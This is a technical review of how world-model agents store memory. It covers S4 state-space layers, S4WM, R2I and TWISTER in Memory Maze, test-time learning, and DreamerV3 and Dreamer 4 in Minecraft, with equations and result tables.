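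### How S4 stores the past

S4 starts from an equation in continuous time. An input signal $u(t)$ drives a hidden state $x(t)$ of $N$ numbers, which determines the output $y(t)$:

$$x'(t) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t)$$

(A further term, $Du(t)$, passes the input straight to the output and plays no part in memory.) To handle a sequence of separate steps, the layer converts these matrices with a step size $\Delta$:

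$$
\bar A = \big(I - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}A\big)^{-1}\big(I + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}A\big), \qquad
\bar B = \big(I - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}A\big)^{-1}\Delta B, \qquad \bar C = C
$$

This gives the linear recurrence $x_k = \bar A x_{k-1} + \bar B u_k$. If the state starts at zero, writing out the recurrence step by step turns it into a convolution:

$$y_k = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \bar K_i\, u_{k-i}, \qquad \bar K_i = \bar C \bar A^{\,i} \bar B$$

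Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs so far, and the weight of an input depends only on $i$, the number of steps since it arrived. During training, the layer can therefore compute the weights once and apply them to the whole sequence in parallel. A GRU can't do this, because its gates change with the input.

The choice of $A$ matters a great deal, since repeated multiplication by an unsuitable matrix makes old inputs vanish or explode. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, cite an earlier model of this kind that classified handwritten digits one pixel at a time. Its accuracy was 60% with a random matrix and 98% with the HiPPO matrix, which S4 also uses as its starting value. With rows and columns numbered from 0, that matrix is

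$$
A_{nk} = -\begin{cases}\sqrt{(2n+1)(2k+1)} & n>k\\ n+1 & n=k\\ 0 & n<k\end{cases}
\qquad B_n=\sqrt{2n+1}.
$$

The matrix comes from *HiPPO* (Gu, Dao and colleagues, 2020), which treats memory as a compression problem. The goal is to keep $N$ numbers that let us reconstruct the input history as accurately as possible, and to update them with every new input. These numbers are the coefficients of a series of polynomials. The first coefficient stores a weighted average of the past, and later ones add finer detail about when the input changed.

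With only one coefficient, a simple version of the update is $x_k = (1-\Delta)x_{k-1} + \Delta u_k$, which is the GRU's update with a gate value of $\Delta$. So a GRU unit keeps one running average, while S4 keeps many coefficients that describe the same stretch of history.

*How to Train Your HiPPO* (Gu, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) later showed that S4 weights an input from $k$ steps ago in proportion to $e^{-\Delta k}$, which gives a typical memory span of $1/\Delta$ steps. At the start of training, $\Delta$ is between 0.001 and 0.1, so the spans range from 10 to 1,000 steps. At $\Delta = 0.001$, an input from 500 steps ago has 61% of the weight of the newest one. A GRU has to learn such a long memory during training.

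The initialisation alone isn't always enough. When models had to repeat their input after a delay of 1,000 steps, S4's error was 0.31 with $A$ and $B$ fixed at their initial values and 0.04 when training could adjust them. An LSTM and a transformer did no better than guessing, with an error of 0.43.

### Three models, one set of recordings

S4WM computes each latent $z_t$ from the current image alone. It combines the previous latent with the action and passes the result through six blocks, each containing two S4 layers and a small feedforward network. The output $h_t$ feeds the prior and the image decoder. The transformer model follows TransDreamer's TSSM and differs from S4WM mainly in using transformer layers instead of S4 blocks.

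The RSSM differs in more ways. Its encoder also receives $h_t$, and its gradients stopped after 48 steps in the 3D tests and 50 in the 2D tests, whereas S4WM could learn from a whole episode. S4WM also has a much larger recurrent state. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022) points out that an S4 layer amounts to one large system with a separate state for every channel. With 512 channels and the usual 64 numbers per channel, S4WM's 12 layers hold about 393,000 numbers, compared with 2,048 in the RSSM's recurrent vector. Parameter counts in the 3D tests were closer, at 41 million for S4WM, 44 million for the transformer and 54 million for the RSSM.

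A scripted policy recorded 30,000 episodes in each 3D environment and 10,000 in each 2D one, each with a new layout. Each episode has two phases. In the context phase, the policy visits the whole environment while the model receives the images. In the query phase, the policy returns to some of the same places, but the model receives only the actions and must predict the images.

The environments are deterministic and the context shows everything relevant, so there is only one correct future. Deng and colleagues could therefore use the mean squared error between the imagined and real images as their main measure. All three models reconstructed observed images well, so a poor image decoder can't explain much larger errors in imagination. In a maze with four rooms, for example, the reconstruction error was 1.7 for S4WM and 2.4 for the transformer.

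### Returning to earlier rooms

The first test uses 3D mazes with two, four or ten rooms. The policy walks through all the rooms, returns to the first and then visits them again in the same order. In Four Rooms, the model observes 501 steps and then imagines 500. Each imagined view usually matches one observed about 500 steps earlier, so the task is similar to remembering the red object.

The imagination error in Four Rooms was 219.4 for the RSSM, 224.4 for the transformer and 44.0 for S4WM. All three captured the general layout, but the RSSM and the transformer often got wall colours, object colours and object positions wrong. S4WM made only small mistakes in object positions.

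The RSSM and the transformer made large errors within the first 50 imagined steps, before much drift could build up, which suggests that forgetting was part of the problem. Their errors also fell periodically when the agent passed through a corridor, where the actions vary less, so steadily growing drift does not fully explain the total error.

In Ten Rooms, the models observed 1,101 steps and imagined 900, and all did badly. The transformer's error rose to 360.4. S4WM's rose to 224.4, the same as the transformer's error in Four Rooms. The matching views were around 1,000 steps old, at the upper end of S4's initial memory spans.

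After the context phase, a second test moved the agent back to a random point in its past. The model then had to predict what had happened from that point, given the same actions. It had to work out where the agent was by comparing up to 20 new images with its memory. This kind of search suits attention, and the transformer did best in Two Rooms, where the context was 301 steps. The transformer could recall the scene there even without the new images. S4WM did best with the longer contexts of Four Rooms and Ten Rooms.

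### Predicting rewards and updating memory

The reward test uses a 2D hallway with a coloured square in a room at the left end and two squares to choose from at the right end. The agent earns a reward if it reaches the square that matches the one on the left. Randomly coloured objects in the hallway are distractions. The policy picks between the two squares at random, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

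Deng and colleagues first let the models observe every image, including those in the query phase. S4WM predicted the reward correctly every time in hallways 100, 200 and 400 cells wide. The transformer's accuracy fell from 100% to about 70% and then 50%, while the RSSM stayed near chance. When the models had to imagine the query phase, S4WM remained at 100%, but the transformer was near chance even in the shortest hallway.

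In the shortest hallway, the transformer predicted every reward when it could observe the images, so it had evidently remembered the colour. In imagination, without the images, it scored near chance, mainly because it lost track of the agent's position.

The last test requires the model to update its memory. In the context phase, the agent visits all the keys and doors without touching them. In the query phase, it picks up keys and tries doors, and each door it opens uses up a key. To predict whether the next door will open, the model must track which keys are left. The table shows the imagination errors.

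| World model | Three keys | Five keys | Seven keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSSM with TBTT | 5.16 | 6.36 | 6.28 |
| Transformer-XL | 1.27 | 6.05 | 9.24 |
| S4WM | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

S4WM succeeded in the key test even though an S4 layer has no gate that can replace a stored fact when the agent uses a key. The nonlinear networks between the layers probably help the model combine old and new information. Removing them raised S4WM's error in Four Rooms from 44.0 to 68.6, but Deng and colleagues did not repeat this ablation in the key test.

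A simple planner also used each world model to choose actions. It considered every combination of picking up one key and trying one door, then chose the one that the model predicted would open the required door. With S4WM, it opened every door. With three, five and seven keys, it succeeded in 100%, 40% and 57% of cases using the transformer, and in 0%, 60% and 43% using the RSSM. These percentages match whole numbers out of three, five and seven doors, so they appear to come from very few trials.

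### How far a 128-step cache reaches

The transformer in these tests had a cache of 128 steps, while the contexts ran from 76 to 1,101 steps, so S4WM's lead over the transformer does not by itself show that S4 has a better memory. Deng and colleagues chose this cache length because it brought the transformer's speed and memory use closest to S4WM's. Their comparison is useful for someone with a fixed computing budget, but it does not test what attention can do when the whole history is available.

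A Transformer-XL can still use some information from steps that have left its cache. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the architecture to process long texts in segments. Each layer caches its activations from earlier steps, and later steps can attend to them. Those cached activations contain information from still earlier steps.

Suppose that each layer can look back 128 steps. At step 600, the top layer can use activations from step 472 onwards. The layer below computed the activation at step 472 using information from step 344 onwards, and so on down the stack. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) gives the maximum extension as the number of layers multiplied by the cache length. The transformer in the 3D tests had 12 layers and the one in the 2D tests had 10, which gives

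$$12 \times 128 = 1{,}536 \text{ steps} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10 \times 128 = 1{,}280 \text{ steps}.$$

In theory, this covered even the longest context, but information from 500 steps ago needs at least four hops to reach the present. At each hop, the model has to copy the room's details into a later activation before anything indicates whether they will matter. The transformer then has much the same problem as a recurrent network and can no longer look up an old observation directly, which is its main advantage. In Dai and colleagues' design, gradients also stop at the cached activations, as they do at chunk boundaries in TBTT.

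*Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) distinguishes this theoretical reach from the effective context length, the distance over which a model uses information. Dai and colleagues found that caching increased the effective length from about 300 words to about 700 on the hardest tenth of the words in a language test.

The hallway test gives some idea of the effective length in a world model. Judging by the episode lengths, the coloured square appeared 100 to 200 steps before the end of the shortest hallway, 200 to 400 before the end of the middle one and 400 to 800 before the end of the longest. The transformer's accuracy with all images visible fell from 100% to about 70% and then to chance, even though all these distances were well within its theoretical reach of 1,280 steps.

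### What longer caches changed

An appendix to the 2023 paper reports the same room tests with longer caches. The table shows the imagination errors, along with those of S5WM, a version of S4WM that uses the simplified S5 layer.

| World model | Four Rooms | Ten Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, 128-step cache | 224.4 | 360.4 |
| Transformer-XL, 256-step cache | 124.4 | 295.1 |
| Transformer-XL, 512-step cache | 38.4 | 277.6 |
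| S4WM | 44.0 | 224.4 |
| S5WM | 19.2 | 159.2 |

With a 512-step cache, the transformer slightly outperformed S4WM in Four Rooms. The matching views there are about 500 steps old, so the cache was just long enough to reach them directly. The transformer's poor original result therefore came mostly from its short cache, and the general claim that S4 remembers better than transformers doesn't hold, at least in this maze.

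S4WM kept its lead in Ten Rooms, but even the transformer's longest cache reached only about halfway back to the matching views. In the teleport version of Ten Rooms, the 512-step transformer recalled past scenes better than S4WM. Attention may be better at finding the right moment once the cache covers enough of the past. S5WM had lower errors than S4WM and the transformer in the ordinary room test, so better recurrent layers can also narrow or reverse a transformer's advantage.

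A full-window test would give the transformer direct access to all 2,001 steps of a Ten Rooms episode. If its error then fell to around 40, as it did in Four Rooms, limited access to past steps would explain most of the failure. If the error stayed above 200, the failure would have another cause, perhaps that the model loses track of the agent's position or drifts during its 900 imagined steps. The 128-step test could not distinguish between these explanations, and the 512-step test could do so only in the smaller mazes.

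The 2D tests are less conclusive about transformers because Deng and colleagues ran them only with the 128-step cache. In the shortest hallway, the actions from all 51 imagined steps fitted in the cache, but the transformer still lost the agent's position. A longer cache might not fix this failure, which is consistent with Lu and colleagues' argument that transformers struggle to work out a current state from a series of changes. With three keys, the whole history also fitted in the cache for about the first 50 imagined steps, but the transformer's average error over the full query phase was still about 30 times S4WM's.

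### Simple environments

The deterministic environments made the comparison easier to interpret but limited what it could test. In a game with random events, several futures may be correct, and an image error can penalise a model for predicting a plausible one that did not happen. A world model for such a game also needs to represent uncertainty, which these tests barely required. The context phase always showed the whole environment, whereas a real agent has to decide where to explore and may never observe an important room.

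The images were also simple. On the more varied 3D scenes of DMLab, S4WM did somewhat worse than TECO, a transformer-based video model, scoring 20.6 to TECO's 21.9 on a standard measure of image quality. This comparison doesn't isolate the backbone either, because TECO had 169 million parameters and a pretrained image encoder, while S4WM had 41 million and learned its encoder from scratch.

### Where the memory sits

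Deng and colleagues also ran the Memory Maze probes. The table reports their results in the same measures as the original probe results, with their squared errors converted into errors in grid cells.

| World model | Walls, 9 × 9 | Walls, 15 × 15 | Object error, 9 × 9 | Object error, 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSSM with TBTT | 95.0% | 81.7% | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| Transformer-XL | 86.4% | 79.8% | 3.2 | 5.9 |
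| S4WM | 88.4% | 80.2% | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| S5WM | 98.3% | 81.8% | 1.3 | 5.0 |

The RSSM beat S4WM on every measure, even though S4WM had imagined the rooms much more accurately. Deng and colleagues suggest that the probe's inputs, $h_t$ and $z_t$, left out S4WM's longer-term information. In an RSSM, $h_t$ is the memory itself, but in S4WM it is only the output of the last block, which may contain little beyond what the model needs for its next prediction. The longer-term information is in the hidden states of the S4 layers, which are too large to give to the probe.

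S5 layers have much smaller hidden states, so the researchers could give the hidden states to the probe instead. S5WM then did far better than the RSSM in the small maze but still misplaced objects by five cells in the large one. Part of the gain may come from the S5 layers themselves, since they also improved imagination.

Where the memory is stored also matters for an agent. If the actor and critic receive only $h_t$ and $z_t$, they may have the same difficulty as the probe, and the agent may choose actions without information the world model still holds.

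## Memory Maze revisited: structured state-space agents and learning during an episode

Deng and colleagues tested S4WM without an agent, so they could not determine whether a policy performs worse when it receives only the output of the S4 layers. Samsami and colleagues trained an agent called Recall to Imagine (R2I), which replaces the GRU in DreamerV3 with structured state-space layers.

### How R2I works

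R2I computes each latent $z_t$ from the current image alone. In Memory Maze, its world model has five structured state-space layers, each followed by a nonlinear transformation. The output of the last layer, $h_t$, feeds the prior and the prediction heads. The hidden states of all five layers, together called $x_t$, carry information to the next step, whereas a GRU uses the same vector as its output and its memory.

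R2I's hidden state has 512 values per layer, or 2,560 in total. This is the same order of magnitude as the 2,048 in Dreamer's recurrent vector and far below the 393,000 in S4WM, so a larger memory probably doesn't explain the difference between R2I and Dreamer.

S4WM trains by convolution, which yields the output at every step but the hidden state only at the last one. R2I needs the hidden state at every step, because an imagined rollout starts from each of them. It therefore uses a method called a parallel scan. Step $n$ of the recurrence applies the map $x \mapsto A_n x + b_n$, where $A_n = \bar A$ and $b_n = \bar B u_n$. Applying step $i$ and then step $j$ gives another map of the same form:

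$$
(A_i,\, b_i)\ \text{then}\ (A_j,\, b_j) \;=\; (A_j A_i,\; A_j b_i + b_j)
$$

The computer can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, all at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so a sequence of 1,024 steps needs only ten levels of pairing. Samsami and colleagues also modified the scan to reset the hidden state wherever a new episode begins inside a training sequence.

### What the policy has to read

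Samsami and colleagues compared policies that received $z_t$ with $h_t$, $x_t$ or both. In memory-intensive tasks, policies generally needed $x_t$, and learning could break down when they received only $h_t$ and $z_t$.

The difference was smaller in Memory Maze, although the policy without $x_t$ still did worse and its performance declined as training went on. When the researchers added a loss that trained $h_t$ to predict object locations, all three policies did about equally well. This supports Deng and colleagues' explanation for S4WM's poor probe results, which is that without such a loss, the layers' output can omit facts that their hidden states still contain.

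However, giving the policy more inputs can make its learning less stable, because the meaning of the world model's internal states shifts during training. R2I's policy receives both $h_t$ and $x_t$ in Memory Maze, but only $h_t$ in some simpler tasks, including the first memory test below.

### Simple tests of memory length

*BSuite* is a collection of small diagnostic tasks. In its Memory Length task, the first observation determines which action is correct at the end of the episode. In Discounting Chain, the first action determines a reward that arrives only after a delay, so the difficulty is credit assignment.

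DreamerV3 learned both tasks at delays of up to about 30 steps, while Samsami and colleagues found that R2I still succeeded at considerably longer delays. They trained ten runs at each delay, and every run either reached the maximum reward or failed.

The length of the training sequences may explain much of this kind of result. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the tasks, describes a recurrent agent trained by backpropagating gradients through 30 steps, which was also the limit of its memory. R2I has a similar limit. When Samsami and colleagues trained it on 64-step sequences, it failed completely in episodes longer than 64 steps, but it continued to succeed when they trained it on 256-step sequences.

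R2I's layers start training with memory spans of 10 to 1,000 steps, but in Memory Maze its reward still rose with each increase in training sequence length, from 64 steps to 128, 256 and 1,024. Evidently the initialisation alone was not enough, and the layers also needed training sequences that contained both the clue and the moment when the agent had to use it. R2I normally trains on sequences of 1,024 steps, which the parallel scan makes practical.

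*POPGym* (2023) offers harder tests, with 15 partially observable environments and 13 baseline agents that have no world model. Samsami and colleagues chose the three environments that require an agent to remember the most items at once.

| Environment | Task | Items to remember (easy, medium, hard) | R2I's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepeatPrevious | Repeat the observation from a fixed number of steps ago | 4, 32, 64 | Best agent on medium and hard |
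| Autoencode | Watch a sequence, then reproduce it | 52, 104, 156 | Best agent on easy and medium |
| Concentration | Find matching pairs of face-down cards | 104, 208, 104 | Level with DreamerV3 on easy, slightly better on medium |

Each item in Autoencode has four possible values, so remembering the 104 items in the medium version requires 104 × 2 = 208 bits. That is not far below the upper limit of 272 bits for the largest Memory Maze. But Autoencode shows every item directly and tests the agent's memory throughout the second half of the episode, whereas Memory Maze does neither.

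The Concentration results are weaker evidence about memory, because an agent can make some progress just by not turning over cards that are already face up. The model-free agents with memory did no better on this task than a network without memory. Samsami and colleagues estimate from all these tests that R2I can remember about 100 steps back.

A structured state-space layer does not guarantee good memory. Of the 13 agents in POPGym, the one that used S4D, a close relative of S4, did worst. It often produced invalid numbers, probably because its gradients exploded, and it could not handle several episodes in one training sequence.

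### Three backbones in the same mazes

Samsami and colleagues trained R2I on Memory Maze for 400 million steps. It scored 33.6, 52.0, 58.1 and 40.9 in the four mazes, from smallest to largest. They call this "superhuman performance" in their abstract, but R2I beat the one human player in only three mazes, and its lead in the 13 × 13 maze was only 2.6 points. In the largest maze, it reached 60% of the human score.

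Burchi and colleagues later trained DreamerV3, TWISTER and R2I in the same four mazes. TWISTER is the transformer agent from the Atari comparison that uses a contrastive loss. The first three rows of the table show averages over three runs of 100 million steps.

| Player | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 with TBTT | 32.7 | 33.0 | 22.1 | 6.0 |
| TWISTER | 28.2 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 23.1 |
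| R2I | 32.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| R2I after 400 million steps | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |

No backbone was best in every maze. DreamerV3 and R2I performed equally well in the smallest, where a GRU evidently has enough memory. R2I was far ahead in the two medium-sized mazes. In the largest, TWISTER scored slightly higher than R2I, and both more than tripled DreamerV3's score.

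R2I's score in the largest maze doubled between 100 and 400 million steps, so its memory had not reached its limit at 100 million steps. Burchi and colleagues did not train TWISTER for 400 million steps, so it is unclear which agent would have scored higher at that point. The longer R2I runs confirm the earlier result, including that R2I still scores far below the human in the 15 × 15 maze.

The comparison also varies more than the backbone. DreamerV3 had 201 million parameters, R2I 93 million and TWISTER 59 million, so a small network does not explain DreamerV3's worse results. But DreamerV3 trained on 64-step sequences, while the other two trained on 1,024-step sequences. Each of its updates also used only 1,024 recorded steps, compared with 4,096 for the others. R2I's poor results with short sequences suggest that the shorter sequences hurt DreamerV3 considerably. A GRU trained on 1,024-step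 sequences would make a fairer comparison, although it would have to process the steps one after another.

### How far back TWISTER could attend

TWISTER attended to only eight steps per layer in Atari. For the mazes, Burchi and colleagues raised this to 256 steps, or about a minute of play. TWISTER's five layers extend its theoretical reach to 1,280 steps, but it can attend directly to only the last 256.

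In the largest maze, TWISTER reached a target about every 173 steps. With six objects, each one became the target roughly once every 1,040 steps. The agent may pass an object in between, but it will often need a location it last saw more than 256 steps ago. TWISTER's score therefore shows that a transformer with a moderate window can beat DreamerV3, but not what attention could do over the whole 4,000-step episode.

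The contrastive loss may have helped too. Burchi and colleagues also built Memory Maze 2D, in which the agent sees the 3 × 3 cells around it from above, and trained TWISTER on it without that loss. In the largest 2D maze, TWISTER scored 72.0, compared with 46.2 for DreamerV3 and 171.6 for R2I. In the three smaller ones, it did worse than DreamerV3. The researchers tentatively attribute this to attention's lack of bias toward recent steps.

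### Learning the maze during the episode

All three agents stop learning when training ends, so they can store a new maze's layout only in their internal states or, for TWISTER, in the cached activations. Burchi and colleagues' method, test-time model-based reinforcement learning, also stores the layout in the networks' weights.

1. At the start of a test episode, the agent makes a temporary copy of its trained world model, actor and critic. It also creates an empty replay buffer for this episode.
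2. After each action, it adds the new observation to that buffer.
3. It then draws a small batch of recorded sequences, half from the current episode and half from the original training data, and updates the world model on them.
4. The actor and critic practise on rollouts from the updated model, again for 15 imagined steps.
5. The agent takes its next action with the updated policy. At the end of the episode, it discards the temporary copies.

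The encoder and decoder stay fixed during these updates, so the image loss does not contribute. The model learns mainly from the dynamics loss, which trains it to predict the next latent. At step 600, the buffer still holds the images from step 100, so the model can learn from them again even if its internal state has lost them.

The table shows the scores with test-time learning and, in brackets, the change from the same agent without it.

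| Agent | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 with TBTT | 32.5 (−0.2) | 37.8 (+4.8) | 32.5 (+10.4) | 7.9 (+1.9) |
| TWISTER | 30.6 (+2.4) | 42.1 (+8.6) | 42.3 (+12.6) | 31.5 (+8.4) |
| R2I | 32.3 (−0.2) | 47.8 (+1.9) | 53.0 (+7.1) | 29.3 (+9.0) |
| R2I after 400 million steps | 33.8 (+0.1) | 52.4 (+0.1) | 63.0 (+2.9) | 54.1 (+12.1) |

Test-time learning raised the longer-trained R2I's score in the largest maze from 42.0 to 54.1, closing almost half of the gap to the human. The benefit grew during the episode as the agent collected more observations. By step 4,000, R2I was earning rewards 54% faster than it did without test-time learning, as one would expect if the updates were storing the layout of the maze.

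DreamerV3 gained little in the largest 3D maze, even though its score in the largest 2D maze quadrupled. Perhaps it explored the 3D maze too poorly to collect useful recordings. It also learned from only 512 recorded steps per update at test time, while the other agents used 2,048.

### Is it the new data or the extra computation?

Test-time learning performs thousands of additional updates, which might improve an agent even if it learned nothing about the current maze. To check this, Burchi and colleagues ran the same number of updates on the original training data alone. They ran this check only in the largest 2D maze, where the human scored 201.0.

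| Updates during the test episode | DreamerV3 | TWISTER | R2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 72.0 | 171.6 |
| Training data only | 47.0 | 69.2 | 171.7 |
| Current episode only | 117.6 | 167.6 | 218.8 |
| Both | 185.0 | 240.1 | 244.3 |
| Both, with the actor and critic fixed | 47.8 | 50.2 | 158.5 |

The extra updates made almost no difference without data from the current episode, so computation alone does not explain the gain. The evidence for this is strong in the 2D maze. The same probably holds in 3D, but the researchers did not run the control there.

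Training on a mix of old data and data from the current episode also worked better than training on the current episode alone. Early in an episode, the agent has only a few observations, and a model trained only on them can overfit and degrade the policy.

When the researchers updated only the world model, the gain disappeared (last row of the table), which complicates the idea that the gain comes from better memory in the world model. They explain that the model's internal states change during the updates, so a fixed actor and critic can no longer use them correctly. But an actor that trains in one maze can also learn its routes directly. Some of the memory may therefore be in the weights of the actor and critic, and some of the gain may come from better route planning.

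The method is slow. One episode in the largest 3D maze took R2I 39 minutes, more than twice as long as it lasts at normal speed, so the agent could not keep up in real time. The agent must also keep its training data available.

In the largest 2D maze, updating only every eighth step cut evaluation time to about an eighth and kept roughly half to two thirds of the gain, depending on the agent. Updating the encoder and decoder as well raised evaluation time in the 3D maze to 1.04 hours without improving the score.

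### Better images, lower scores

Burchi and colleagues also measured how well each world model predicted 64 frames of video in the largest 3D maze. The table includes two of their five measures. A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means less error in individual pixels. A lower Fréchet video distance (FVD) means the overall statistics of the predicted videos are closer to those of the real ones.

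| World model | Game score | PSNR | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 6.0 | 25.0 | 67.7 |
| TWISTER | 23.1 | 24.6 | 63.8 |
| R2I | 20.3 | 21.1 | 114.1 |
| R2I after 400 million steps | 42.0 | 21.7 | 111.1 |
| DreamerV3 with test-time learning | 7.9 | 26.2 | 61.7 |
| R2I after 400 million steps, with test-time learning | 54.1 | 26.0 | 70.7 |

DreamerV3 beat R2I on all five measures, but R2I's game score was more than three times as high. R2I's squared pixel error was about 2.5 times as large as DreamerV3's, based on the difference in PSNR. Even after 400 million steps, when R2I scored seven times as much as DreamerV3, R2I's predicted images were still worse.

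One reason may be that DreamerV3's image networks were twice as wide, which could help it draw walls and textures more accurately, and these take up most of the picture. A distant object that covers 5 × 5 pixels occupies only 0.6% of a 64 × 64 image, so predicting it in the wrong room barely raises the average error over all pixels. The same mistake can send the agent far in the wrong direction.

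The videos were also only 64 frames long, and the agent may have recently seen much of what comes into view. A model can predict those frames well without remembering anything from hundreds of steps earlier. The fifth measure, the KL divergence between predicted and actual latents, is no better for comparing agents, because each model has its own latents.

Image quality is more useful for comparing versions of the same model than for comparing different models. For all three agents, test-time learning improved every measure of image quality and the score in the largest maze. But the size of the improvement in image quality predicts the score poorly. DreamerV3 with test-time learning had the highest PSNR in the table but scored only 7.9.

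Video tests can depend more directly on memory. Deng and colleagues, for example, had models predict rooms they had already visited. *On Memory* (2025) uses a similar test in a two-room maze. The model observes a sequence of frames and must then reproduce it in imagination, given only a short starting context. However, the longest sequence is 50 steps, much shorter than the span at which Dreamer fails.

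### Testing predicted rewards

One could also test whether the model predicts a reward when the agent is about to reach an object it remembers but cannot see. This is more relevant to the policy because the actor and critic learn from predicted rewards, not images.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Perception into Imagination*, built such a test for a version of DreamerV3 with an explicit memory. Separate networks detect the coloured objects and estimate the agent's movements, and the agent keeps a list of each object's location. During imagination, it updates the target's relative position after every predicted movement.

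In the test, the model receives the real history and then predicts rewards over the next 15 recorded actions without any more images. The score is the reward predicted around the moment of arrival minus the reward predicted over an equally long stretch at other times, so it is not a probability or an accuracy. A model that predicts no reward at the target should score close to zero.

In the 9 × 9 maze, a model whose reward head had no direct access to the remembered position scored 0.482 for visible targets and 0.154 for targets out of view. With direct access, the scores rose to 0.679 and 0.587, and the agent's return from 19.7 to 25.2. Without it, the reward predictions made little use of the object's position, even though the agent's explicit memory contained it. An average over pixels could easily hide this weakness.

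The full agent also learned quickly. In the 13 × 13 maze it scored 30.4 after one million steps, while Li and colleagues measured 2.9 for ordinary DreamerV3 after the same number of steps and 6.7 for R2I after three million. The comparison between types of memory is unfair because the detection and movement networks had already trained on labelled data from the simulator. Training was also far shorter than the 100 million steps in the three-way comparison, so the scores mainly reflect how fast each agent learned.

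Reward predictions can be misleading too. Li and colleagues trained a variant in which the target's relative position stayed fixed during imagination, even as the agent moved. Giving the reward head this outdated position raised the score for targets out of view from 0.063 to 0.146, but the agent's return fell from 17.2 to 12.1.

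## Minecraft: from DreamerV3's recurrent state to Dreamer 4's ten-second window

Minecraft's worlds are practically endless, and an experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to obtain a diamond. Two agents have done it: DreamerV3, which carries the past in an RSSM, and Dreamer 4, which uses a transformer with a context window of less than ten seconds. Neither success is strong evidence of long memory, because the agents' inputs, the game's display and a list of subtasks supply much of what the agents would otherwise have to remember.

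### Diamonds from scratch

A player who wants a diamond has to cut wood, turn it into planks and sticks, build a crafting table, and make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone. The player then makes a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, smelts the ore into ingots in a furnace, and makes an iron pickaxe, which can mine the diamond ore deep underground.

Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items on this route in an episode. The agent also gained 0.01 points for each heart of health it recovered and lost 0.01 points for each heart it lost. An episode ended when the agent died or after 36,000 steps (30 minutes at 20 steps per second).

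Ten DreamerV3 agents each trained for 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. All ten found at least one diamond, without human demonstrations and with the same settings that DreamerV3 uses for other games. Three agents without a world model (PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA) never found one. At the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. Its average return was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, the best of the other three.

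The researchers simplified the game in several ways. Blocks broke faster, because a policy that samples a new action at every step rarely holds down one key long enough to break them at normal speed. A single action crafted an item, whereas a human player opens a menu and arranges the ingredients with the mouse. The environment also kept the jump key pressed for 200 milliseconds, since a shorter press may not trigger a jump.

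### What DreamerV3 has to remember

DreamerV3 sees more than the picture on the screen. Along with a 64 × 64 image, it receives these inputs at every step:

- the number of each item in its inventory, for more than 400 kinds of item
- the largest number of each item that it has held so far in the episode
- the item it has equipped
- its health, hunger and breath

The second input, the largest count reached for each item, is a memory that the environment maintains for the agent. When an agent places its only crafting table, the table leaves its inventory, but the largest count still shows that the agent once had one. Each item earns a point only once, so the world model's reward head needs information about whether the agent has already obtained it. Without the largest counts, the recurrent state might have to preserve that information for most of a 30-minute episode.

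The rewards also divide the task into shorter parts. DreamerV3's discount factor has a range of 333 steps, or about 17 seconds of Minecraft. A reward 24,000 steps away has a weight of $0.997^{24{,}000} \approx 10^{-31}$, so the agent can learn to cut its first tree from the rewards for logs, planks and tools, but not from the reward for a diamond.

Most of the information missing from the inputs is spatial, such as where the agent left its crafting table, which caves it has explored and how to get back to a vein of iron. Remembering these places would save time, but the agent can usually build another table or dig somewhere else instead. An experiment without the inventory inputs would show how much the recurrent state can retain by itself, but Hafner and colleagues did not report one.

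### How Dreamer 4 predicts the next frame

In September 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) introduced Dreamer 4, which replaced the RSSM with two transformers totaling 2 billion parameters. A tokenizer compresses each frame, and a dynamics model predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions.

The tokenizer pads a 360 × 640 image slightly, divides it into 960 patches, and compresses them to 8,192 numbers. During training, it reconstructs the image with up to 90% of the patches missing from its input. Hafner and colleagues found that this made objects in the generated videos more spatially consistent. They then froze the tokenizer and trained the dynamics model on its output.

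DreamerV3's recurrent vector has 8,192 elements. Dreamer 4 happens to keep the same number of values for each frame in its window, so a full window of 192 frames contains about 1.6 million values.

The dynamics model learns by removing noise. For each frame $t$, training mixes the compressed frame $z_t$ with random noise $\epsilon_t$:

$$
\tilde z_t = (1-\tau_t)\,\epsilon_t + \tau_t z_t
$$

The signal level $\tau_t$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean frame, and each frame has its own level. The model receives the noisy frames and the actions and outputs an estimate $\hat z_t$ of each clean frame. The basic loss is

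$$
\mathcal{L}_t = (0.9\,\tau_t + 0.1)\,\|\hat z_t - z_t\|^2 .
$$

Typical diffusion models need 64 or more passes through the network to turn noise into an image. Dreamer 4 needs only four, because a second loss trains it to cover in one large step the distance that it would otherwise cover in two smaller ones. To generate a frame, it starts from pure noise and applies this update at $\tau = 0, \tfrac14, \tfrac12$ and $\tfrac34$:

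$$
z \;\leftarrow\; z + \frac{1/4}{1-\tau}\,(\hat z - z)
$$

In each pass, the model makes a new estimate of the frame and moves the noisy frame towards it. The four passes cover a quarter, a third, a half and then all of the remaining distance.

To reduce drift, Dreamer 4 estimates the clean frame directly. The usual alternative, estimating the direction from noise to image, can cause small errors that build up over a long video. During generation, Dreamer 4 also adds a little noise to the past frames, which makes it less sensitive to flaws in its own output.

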